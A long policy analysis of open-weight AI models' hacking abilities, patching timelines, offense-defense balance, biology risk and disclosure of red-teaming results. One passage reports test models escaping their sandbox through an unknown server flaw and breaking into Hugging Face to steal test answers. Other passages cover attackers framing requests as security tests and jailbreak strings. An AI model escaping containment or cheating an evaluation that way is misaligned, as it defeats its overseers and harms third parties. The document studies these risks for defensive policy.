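One model catching up might be a fluke. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before GLM-5.3 appeared, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag more systematically. It tested open models, matched each with a closed model that had done about as well, and counted the months between the two releases. Recent open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

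The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited an expert with ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

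The other tests were simulated company networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and then stalled. The longer lag could mean GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or was worse at sustaining a long plan, but the test doesn't show which.

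Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. However, V4-Pro got less far, and repeated attempts don't help if a model can't do the next step.

The institute did little to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The networks were also easier to hack than many real ones, since nobody was defending them and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The lag applies only to hacking, and the lag for biology could be longer or shorter.

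CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) independently reached a similar result. It put the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. It also found that the model's refusals depended heavily on whether a request looked malicious. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks that came without a malicious story.

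*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes' joint July study, reports that K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. K3's score of about 32% was therefore all partial credit. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, which is enough for a criminal who has many badly defended targets and doesn't care which one falls.

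The DeepLearning.AI article cites the zero out of 41 as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. That was reasonable for K3, but GLM-5.3 was available about five weeks after the institutes published the result. An average lag hides jumps like this, where one open model fails at a skill in July and a different one nearly matches the April frontier by the end of August.

| Open model | Closed model it roughly matched | Test | Lag |
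|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic's exploit attempts | Nearly 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | AISI's simulated networks | About 5 months |

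AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its study whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's big jump. Open models did repeat it, and they took no longer to do so than they had taken to repeat the smaller advances before it.

### What shortens the lag

American companies often blame distillation, or training on another model's answers. For programming or hacking, the most valuable training material is the whole record of a task, including what the model tried, what went wrong and how it recovered. Copying gives a model successful examples from the start, whereas a model that learns by trial and error may fail thousands of times at a hard task before its first success, and has little to learn from until then.

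*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work and cost about half as much to run. According to TheNote's summary of the report, some researchers suspected that Z.ai had illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from those two models. Either distillation or good engineering could explain Z.ai's rapid progress.

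Distillation is a less convincing explanation for GLM-5.3. Its largest gains were in writing exploits, the skill American companies try hardest to withhold from ordinary customers, and few people could send requests to Mythos Preview. Trusted access keeps a model from would-be copiers as well as criminals, an advantage its supporters seldom mention. A hosted model with filters is more exposed, because a copier needs to get past the filters only often enough to collect a training set.

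Theft would shorten the lag much more. A thief would have the model's full abilities immediately, but the public would get them only if the thief posted the files, as someone did with LLaMA. Nothing in Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 needs theft to explain it. The company trained the model further in simulated workspaces and improved it in two months.

Published methods probably mattered more. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can score, and a good test of exploit-writing supplies them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are public, and Anthropic released the data and software for a similar test, in which models steal simulated money from cryptocurrency programs. Z.ai used ExploitBench and ExploitGym to measure its model and doesn't report training on them, but any developer could build similar tests. Keeping such tests secret would have made it harder for outsiders to check what Mythos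 Preview and its rivals could do, and might not have delayed Z.ai much, since the company had AI agents build many of its training environments.

Once Anthropic had announced that a model could write complete exploits, every other developer knew that the goal was reachable and worth paying for. A company that wants its restriction to last would have to say less about why it is restricting the model, but that would also give defenders less warning.

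### When patching takes longer than the delay

The value of these months depends on how fast repairs reach the people who need them. Suppose maintainers publish a patch on the first day of the head start, and the share of machines without it halves at regular intervals. The figures are invented, but they let us compare Z.ai's two weeks with the roughly 20 weeks between Mythos Preview and the weights of GLM-5.3.

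| Time for half the remaining machines to install the patch | Still exposed after 2 weeks | Still exposed after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 73% | 4% |
| 6 months | 95% | 59% |
| 2 years | 99% | 88% |

For software that updates itself, such as a web browser, 20 weeks is nearly enough and two weeks is far too short. Even 20 weeks achieves little for equipment that is patched slowly. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that cheap open models will do the most damage to industrial control systems, networked cameras and building controls, whose owners often don't know what equipment they have and seldom patch it. A longer restriction would help these owners only if it lasted for years, and no developer has kept a lead that long.

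The table is also optimistic because it assumes every patch was ready on the first day. Defenders found the flaws over several months, and many started late. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had less than 13 weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The export order that month then interrupted access for some users, including the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

Repairing a flaw can make things worse for people who don't install the patch, because the patch shows attackers what was wrong. ExploitBench tests how well a model can use that information. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview took hours to do work that used to take weeks. If Glasswing's discoveries lead to thousands of patches, anyone with a comparable open model gets thousands of starting points for attacking machines that haven't been updated.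 Fixing the flaws is still right, since others would have found many of them anyway, but the head start protects only people who use it to install the patches.

Some critics conclude that restriction isn't worth the trouble. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer believed anyone could confine these abilities to well-meaning users. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from upgrading the infrastructure those actors would attack.

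Both are right that restriction can't be the whole plan. But a delay has some value even if nobody patches anything, because attackers don't have the model during those months. It also harms defenders less than the critics imply if the developer gives many of them early access. The stronger criticism of Glasswing is that it started small and took eight weeks to add the 150 organisations, when the whole head start lasted about 20 weeks.

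### What the next few months cover

The leading models can now do considerably more than Mythos Preview could in April, when it became the first to take over "The Last Ones", a small, weakly defended network with a route through it that its designers had planted. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest simulated network, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two models took it over unaided in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models of the summer, had never succeeded.

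The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company that monitors its network would be harder to attack. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level OpenAI had been unable to rule out for Astra in August.

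GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model with the same ability will appear between March and June 2027. It could take longer, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at this kind of work, hasn't completed the hardest network. It could also come sooner, since Cheng and colleagues' forecast was too slow.

Defenders will find this interval harder to use than the last one. After April they could do a lot by finding known kinds of flaw and installing patches. Against a model that finds its own way into a hardened network, they also need people or systems that notice an intruder, networks divided so that one compromised machine doesn't expose the rest, and backups that an attacker can't reach. These take longer to buy and set up than patches do to install. A hospital that sets its budget once a year might not make any spending decisions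 before June.

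## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

Once a head start ends, attackers and defenders can use the same model. The July industry letter predicted that defenders would benefit more, while Amodei thought attackers were at least as likely to benefit more. Which side gains more depends largely on the target. A software company can send a repair to millions of users within days, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new virus that quickly.

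### What decides the balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to judge whether publishing dangerous knowledge causes more misuse than it prevents. The paper followed the debate over GPT-2's release. It counts code and trained weights among the things a researcher can publish, so its analysis also applies to open-weight models. It covers only security, not benefits such as cheaper products and faster science.

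Publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have got it otherwise. A state intelligence service may not need a published model, and some amateurs could do little with one. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". For open weights, it includes people who can rent a few processors but cannot afford to train a frontier model. Software that lets a model carry out an attack with little supervision extends the zone to people with less skill.

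Defenders, like attackers, benefit from knowledge only if they lacked it and can use it. But for defenders to protect people, an effective defence must also be possible, and someone must build it and get it to those at risk.

Speed matters at each of these stages. A flaw in a program is dangerous from the moment an attacker can exploit it until the last owner installs the repair. AI can help people find the flaw and write the repair faster, but it can't make a hospital take its scanners out of service for an update. The number of people one defender can protect also matters. When the maintainers of a web browser fix a flaw, they protect everyone whose browser updates itself, but each person with a weak password has to change it themselves. Finally, some damage can be undone. A company can restore its files from a backup, though it can't get stolen medical records back from everyone who copied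 them.

A better model can help either attackers or defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Defenders search first, finding and fixing each flaw with probability *d*. Attackers then find each remaining flaw with probability *a*, so the chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))¹⁰⁰.

| Who has the better model | Defenders find | Attackers find | Chance that attackers find at least one unfixed flaw |
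|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 2% | 63% |
| Attackers only | 50% | 20% | Over 99% |
| Both | 95% | 20% | 63% |
| Both, with a more thorough defence | 99% | 20% | 18% |

In the third row, attackers are ten times as good at finding flaws as before but are no better off. In the fourth, they are much worse off. The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. The example also assumes that everyone installs the repairs at once, but the defenders' discoveries do not protect a machine that never gets the repairs.

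Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, if the maker has time to prepare a fix first. A programmer can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and distribute the fix online. They contrasted this with a weakness in master-key systems. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from the key to one room, and the only complete fix was to replace the system in every building. For some viruses there may be no remedy, since scientists still have no vaccine against HIV. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help people design better bunkers.

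They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that attacks using AI often exploit ordinary social habits, which can't be patched like software. For example, people recognise one another by voice, and criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone.

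In 2026 the greatest worry about open models is hacking, which falls within computer security, the field that Shevlane and Dafoe considered most favourable to openness. But publishing a model that can hack isn't as safe as publishing a software flaw. When someone reports a flaw, the program's maker learns exactly what to repair, usually before anyone else hears of it. Releasing a model's weights gives everyone a tool for finding flaws in thousands of programs, and the makers of those programs get no private warning about each flaw.

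Shevlane and Dafoe also asked researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, and to choose the rule that the whole field ought to follow. This is a good way to set a common standard, but it can mislead a developer who wants to predict the effect of one release, because an American company can't make Moonshot or Z.ai follow the same rule.

The same considerations give different answers for different targets.

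| | Software that updates itself | A neglected or badly configured system | A pandemic virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare a defence | Often days or weeks | Often minutes, once the owner notices | Months or years for a vaccine, if one is possible |
| Who has to act | Mainly the maker | Each owner separately | Researchers, regulators, factories, health workers and most of the public |
| Whether the damage can be repaired | Partly, from backups | Partly, from backups | Not for those who die |

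### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both organisations involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face have published accounts of it. According to OpenAI (2026), it began as a test of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could write exploits. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to see the most they could do. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models could install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to get into OpenAI's research network, and moved through it until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its production database to get them.

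Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. When it was published on 16 July, the company didn't yet know whose models were responsible. A malicious dataset had run code on one of its processing machines, and the intruder then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company noticed because it used language models to sort its security alerts. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with the models and datasets that the public downloads.

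Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The hosted models it tried first blocked the requests, as Brookings also reported, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data and stolen credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's systems.

The refusals therefore led Hugging Face to use an open model, and confidentiality was an extra benefit. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in presenting events this way. But OpenAI also says that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two teams made contact.

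In this case open weights helped only the defender, since the attacking models were closed. It is less clear how much the defender needed them, because OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the attack. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it before they need it.

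GLM-5.2 was also less capable at hacking than the models whose work it was analysing. Reading a log takes less skill than finding an unknown flaw, so defenders can do some important jobs with a model several months behind the frontier. The case gives good reason to have capable open models available, but little reason to publish the most capable one.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Few organisations have Hugging Face's engineers or hardware. From September, a great many organisations reported attacks by people using AI agents.

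Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a rise in AI-driven attacks in a 24 November post called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model plan and carry out an intrusion. Security testers had built them to examine systems with permission. The NCSC said attackers were combining these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so by the NCSC's account attackers were using both open and closed models.

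The most prominent of these programs, ARTEX, has no model of its own, so the user must connect it to one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi models among those ARTEX can use. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined. The FBI attributes their popularity to a good balance of ability and cost, and to the lack of visible safeguards when a user presents an attack as a security test.

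Some intruders using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another group compromised customers of a cloud backup service and through them accessed more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

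ARTEX's developer couldn't take back its release. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer denied responsibility for the crimes and eventually removed the code from GitHub, where he had published it. By then other people had copies, and some had made their own versions.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from about 10 a day in September (303 in total) and about 6 a day from April to August. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true number is probably higher. However, companies may report a breach weeks after it happens, and one break-in at a shared supplier can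 lead to many reports. Xinhua doesn't mention AI, but *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks.

The FBI broadened its warning on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. (American agencies must now write "super intelligence" for AI.) Constantin (2026) notes in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the bureau named no victims but listed 102 internet addresses connected with the activity. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks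 targeting U.S. government*.

| Source | Evidence of an increase | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, on the NCSC's post | A "marked rise" since September, without a count | Names them as a cause | Names illegal resale of access |
| FBI, 13 November | Many ARTEX campaigns since August | Lists several, with DeepSeek the most used | Lists Claude and GPT as compatible, without saying how attackers got access |
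| Xinhua, on Japan | 830 breach reports in 16 days | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FBI, 5 December | Campaigns since at least October, without a count | Names ARTEX but no particular model | Names ARTEX but no particular model |

### Why the record doesn't isolate open release

None of these sources shows how many attacks happened because developers published weights. ARTEX appeared in July, Kimi K3's weights came out at the end of that month, and GLM-5.3's followed at the end of August, so a rise that starts in September could be due to the new attack software, the new models, a growing trade in stolen access, or criminals learning from one another.

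Even the popularity of DeepSeek's models among attackers isn't clear evidence that open release helps them, because DeepSeek both publishes its weights and sells cheap hosted access, and the FBI doesn't separate the two. Attackers who downloaded the weights benefited directly from open release, but those who used DeepSeek's own service relied on a hosted model with weak safeguards, and DeepSeek could have blocked their accounts.

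Estimating how much open release helps attackers also requires knowing what they would have done without downloadable models, which nobody has measured. Suppose 80 out of 100 attacks used downloaded models. If the attackers behind 60 of those would have bought resold access to a closed model and succeeded just as often, publication accounted for only 20 attacks. If resold access was too expensive or unreliable for them, the number could be close to 80.

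The evidence about AI in general is more informative. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the maintainers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Martin (2026) also reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC published its warning about AI-assisted attacks.

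These two statements can both be true if the attackers were mostly getting in by other routes. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and its examples included a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs. The FBI describes agents that chain several small configuration errors to take control of a system. No software maker can fix these errors with a single patch, because each organisation has made its own. Defenders have therefore done well where one team can protect millions of people, and badly where each owner has to fix their own systems.

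Repairs can also arrive faster than people install them. According to The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly discovered flaws. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly lead to more attacks on systems whose owners hadn't updated them.

David Chismon, another technology chief at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* agrees about the near term but says AI may improve defence later. This seems right for now, but it could change fairly quickly. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and today's attack programs are noisy enough to detect easily. An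 agent that can find a forgotten key for a criminal can also find it for the owner, who is allowed to search everywhere. Wide access would help many owners do this, if they run the search and fix what it finds.

### Why biology may be different

Biology lacks most of the conditions that help defenders of software. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, to support his claim that defence takes years. The programme was a great success by historical standards. Scientists designed the first vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised them within a year. Yet at the end of 2022 most people in the poorest countries still hadn't received a dose. A better AI model might help most with design, which was already the quickest part. It would help less with clinical trials,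 and less still with building factories and persuading people to be vaccinated.

Wide access also helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, because fewer of them need the model. Almost every organisation with a computer has to protect it, so a vetting programme for cybersecurity will always miss many people with a good reason to apply. Far fewer laboratories and companies make vaccines and treatments, and an AI developer could vet a large share of them. Publishing the weights would add some defenders, such as public-health laboratories in countries the developer overlooks, but it would also give the model to everyone who might want to cause an epidemic.

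This argument faces two good objections. Attackers face slow steps too, since they have to obtain materials, keep cells and viruses alive, and repeat failed experiments. And before anyone knows which virus is coming, governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Done well, these measures would reduce the harm from a new virus and shrink the asymmetry, but they hardly depend on publishing a model's weights.

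Amodei's argument also concerns what happens after an attacker succeeds. It doesn't show how much a model raises the chance of success, which experiments would have to measure.

### The laboratory trial

The most relevant experiment is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use leading AI models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

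The models made no significant difference. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but this too fell just short of statistical significance.

In the March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, AI greatly improved novices' answers to biosecurity questions. AI gave little of that advantage to Hong and colleagues' participants, who had to handle real equipment and cells. A high score on written questions therefore doesn't show that a model will help a beginner complete an experiment.

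However, the trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. A trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the success rate only about a quarter of the time. The trial is strong evidence against a dramatic effect, such as most novices succeeding, but weak evidence against a moderate one, which could matter if millions of people had the model.

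The trial also provides no direct evidence about the models of late 2026, because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025. AI has improved enormously since those models. Open models have passed that level too, since GLM-5.2 roughly matched a closed model from December 2025. Newer models might be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph, for instance, or at noticing which step a beginner has misunderstood. They might also run into the same obstacle, that manual skill takes practice. The trial also didn't cover people with some biological training, who may be the ones in the Goldilocks zone.

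### Anthropic's current thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but he doubted that tests for these thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

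The September decision to treat Opus 5.5 as past a threshold was partly a precaution, so it doesn't prove that the model would enable a novice to complete the laboratory work. But it shows that Anthropic considers safeguards necessary, and most of these would be lost if the weights were published. The lower threshold is therefore more relevant to a developer deciding whether to publish an equally capable model.

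### What would settle the question

For software, investigators could start by recording which model an attacker used and where it ran. The FBI has already identified the models on some ARTEX installations. If it did this for a random sample every month, and separated downloaded weights from official and resold access, it would show how far attackers rely on open release. The FBI could also track what a group of attackers does after a provider bans it. If the group returns within days using a downloaded model, blocking hosted access achieves little while open weights are available. Withholding weights would also achieve little if attackers can switch from open models to resold access just as easily.

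Researchers could use decoy systems to measure how a particular release affects attacks. Before a developer publishes a model, they would connect two groups of machines to the internet. The first group would have weaknesses that only the new model can exploit in tests, and the second would have weaknesses that older models can exploit too. If attackers begin to succeed against the first group after the release, while their success against the second stays about the same, the new model is probably the cause. The researchers would need to repeat this for several releases, because a new attack program that appeared in the same month could produce the same result.

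To assess how much wide access helps defenders, researchers should measure how long owners take to install the repair for each flaw and how long attackers take to exploit the flaw after the repair becomes public. Counting the flaws that people find with an open model isn't enough, because a repair protects a system only once it is installed. A new model favours defence if it shortens the first interval by more than the second. The results would probably differ between web browsers and hospital equipment, and a single average would hide that difference.

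For biology, researchers need to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6%, they would need about 320 participants in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Three groups would be better than two: one with only the internet, one with a hosted model that has its safeguards, and one with an open model whose safeguards have been removed. All participants would work with harmless substitutes for dangerous viruses. Comparing the last two groups would show what publishing the weights adds to the hosted access people already have, which neither existing trial measured. Including some participants with a year or two of laboratory experience would show whether the model helps them more than it helps beginners.

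Governments could measure biological defence by simulating an outbreak and timing how long it takes to detect the disease, then design a countermeasure, manufacture it and deliver it to a whole population. They could repeat the exercise with teams that have better models. If AI cut the total time from years to a few months, Amodei's argument would be much weaker. If it only took a few weeks off the design stage, defenders would still be far too slow.

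## Publishing or withholding the results of red-teaming

Much of the evidence on how far AI helps attackers comes from tests that developers ran or permitted, and the developers decide how much of it to publish. A published finding lets other people check the work and protect themselves, but it may also show an attacker what to try. Software security researchers usually handle this conflict by delaying publication. The American government has treated nuclear weapons research as secret from the start, and in 2011 its advisers tried something similar in biology.

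### A private report with a deadline

Someone who finds a flaw in a program could publish it immediately, which would alert users and attackers at the same time. Telling only the program's maker is safer, but the maker may do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two, and it usually has five steps.

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
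2. The maker confirms the flaw and starts on a repair. If several companies' products have the same flaw, a body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can coordinate their work.
3. The finder keeps quiet for a fixed period. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches other companies' software as well as Google's own, gives makers 90 days, and many other finders do the same. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.
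4. The maker releases a patch. Project Zero then normally waits another 30 days before it publishes the details, so that users have time to install the patch.
5. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder publishes anyway.

The last step, publishing the flaw after a deadline, makes companies act. A maker pays for the repair, but its customers suffer most of the harm from a break-in, and while the flaw stays secret, they can't tell that the maker is neglecting them. With a deadline, the maker knows when customers will find out. Project Zero said in 2019 that makers had met the deadline for well over 90% of the flaws it reported, so it seldom had to publish an unfixed one.

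Delaying publication is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 6% of a collection of secret software flaws each year, which is less than 2% over 90 days. AI probably raises that figure a lot, since attackers and defenders may search with the same model. If attackers had a 5% chance of finding a given flaw each week, they would have about a 48% chance of finding it within 90 days.

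Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, which weakens the argument for shorter disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) counts more than 33,000 serious flaws that defenders found with Claude, some of them in open-source code, much of which depends on volunteers. A deadline can push a company that doesn't want to spend money on repairs, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to make them. Publishing a hundred unrepaired flaws after 90 days would mostly help attackers. Anyone who finds this many flaws should probably send a tested patch with each report.

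### Born secret

By contrast, the US Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 make information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their materials secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from library books may not publish it.

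In 1979 the government went to court to enforce the born-secret rule. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article. Judge Robert Warren ordered it not to. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. Advocates of non-proliferation use much the same argument about model weights. In September 1979, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the magazine printed the article, and no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

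Secrecy failed here because a determined amateur could reconstruct the secret. The lawsuit also undermined it by confirming that Morland was broadly right. An AI developer faces the same problem when it explains why a model is too dangerous to release.

No law makes biological findings secret from the moment they are made. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government advisory panel, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods or the exact mutations. Under its recommendation, public-health officials watching for those mutations in wild birds would receive the full papers privately.

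Sharing the details privately proved unworkable because nobody could agree on how to decide who qualified, and there was no confidence that the details would stay secret once laboratories around the world had them. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured eventual publication in full. In March, the American panel reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, backing full publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript to the journal.

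The panel's original plan was reasonable and would be easier to carry out for AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already vet defenders, and government institutes test unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. These arrangements could supply the trusted recipients that the flu researchers lacked, though some findings would still leak.

### Which findings can wait

Each approach suits some findings from AI tests better than others, depending mainly on whether anyone can repair the problem during the delay.

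| Finding | Who can repair it | What a delay achieves | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a model found in other software | The software's maintainers | Time to write and distribute a patch | Everything, after the patch or the deadline |
| A weakness in a hosted model's safeguards | The developer | Time to block the method for all customers | The method, once the affected developers have responded |
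| A weakness in published weights | Nobody, completely | Time for companies that host the model to add filters | How easily the safeguards fail, almost at once |
| A dangerous capability | Nobody, though the developer can restrict the model | Time to prepare defences | The score and the kind of test, without the procedure |

Coordinated disclosure suits hosted models well because the developer can change the model or its filters for every customer at once. A 90-day deadline is therefore generous, and a few weeks should often be enough. But the fix is less dependable than a software patch, because blocking one phrasing may leave the underlying weakness in place. A method that works on one company's model may also work on another's. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of nonsense text that made ChatGPT, Bard and Claude answer harmful requests, and they told the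 companies before publishing. Researchers who find such a method have to warn several competing companies, and the slowest company to respond determines how long the other companies' users wait to hear about it.

An embargo on red-teaming results protects less when a model's weights are public, because most copies that were vulnerable when the embargo began will still be vulnerable when it ends. Secrecy also matters less for many of these weaknesses, because an attacker who can train away the model's refusals hardly needs a cleverly worded prompt. Honest users most need the warning, such as a hospital whose model reads incoming documents and might follow instructions hidden in one. The American government and Anthropic were therefore right to publish their assessments of GLM-5.3 within about a month of its release.

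A cheap method for restoring the biological knowledge that a developer filtered out of a model deserves much more secrecy than other weaknesses in weights. Publishing the method would spare an attacker the hardest part of the work, and the developer could not patch weights already released. The tester should report that the filter failed and roughly how much the attack cost, but share the method only with the developer and perhaps other developers that use the same kind of filter.

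Testers can usually publish their findings on dangerous capabilities without the procedure, as the flu panel tried to do. Hong and colleagues reported how many novices completed each laboratory task without publishing anything that would help someone make a weapon. But a score alone isn't very useful, so testers should also publish what they spent, how many attempts they allowed and what they compared the model with. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

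Red-teaming results can help an attacker choose a model even if only the score is published. This matters most for open-weight models, because an attacker who reads in an official report that one is unusually good at writing exploits can download it. For a hosted model, the developer can strengthen the safeguards before the score is published.

### Testers without an invitation

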